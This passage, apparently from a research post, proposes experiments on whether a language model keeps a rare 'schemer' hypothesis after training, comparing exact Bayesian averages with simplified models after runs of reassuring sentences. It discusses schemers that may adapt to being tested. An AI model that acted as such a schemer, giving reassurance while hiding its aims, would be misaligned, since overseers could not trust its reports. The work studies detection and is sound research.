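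| Report so far | Exact average | Model that lost the schemer | Model that uses only the most probable writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.204 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 reassuring sentences | 0.286 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 reassuring sentences | 0.484 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 7 reassuring sentences | 0.583 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The three are almost indistinguishable before the report begins but differ widely after five reassuring sentences. Prompts that make a rare hypothesis more probable are therefore much more informative than typical prompts. The experimenters can read the probability after those five sentences without drawing samples. About 110 of the 100,000 training reports would open with five reassuring sentences, so the model would have some examples to learn from.

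Repeating the test after each stage of training could show at which stage averaging fails. If the network's answer after five sentences is 0.48 when tested after next-token training and 0.20 when tested after reward training, the reward training removed the schemer. Planting writers with weights of 10%, 1% and 0.1% could show how rare a hypothesis has to be before a network loses it. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* and *Universal priors* already compared transformers with exact inference on known mixtures, but they used numerical problems rather than theories or characters expressed in ordinary text.

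A planted schemer follows a fixed script, so the experiment can't show how a network would treat a hypothesis whose agent adapts to being tested. It also covers only hypotheses that the experimenters thought of. They could get somewhat closer to the problem of undiscovered theories by withholding one from the training reports, as Krichel and colleagues withheld squares of the grid. The reports would describe every component of the theory but never combine them, and the test would measure how much weight the network gives the theory when the data support it.
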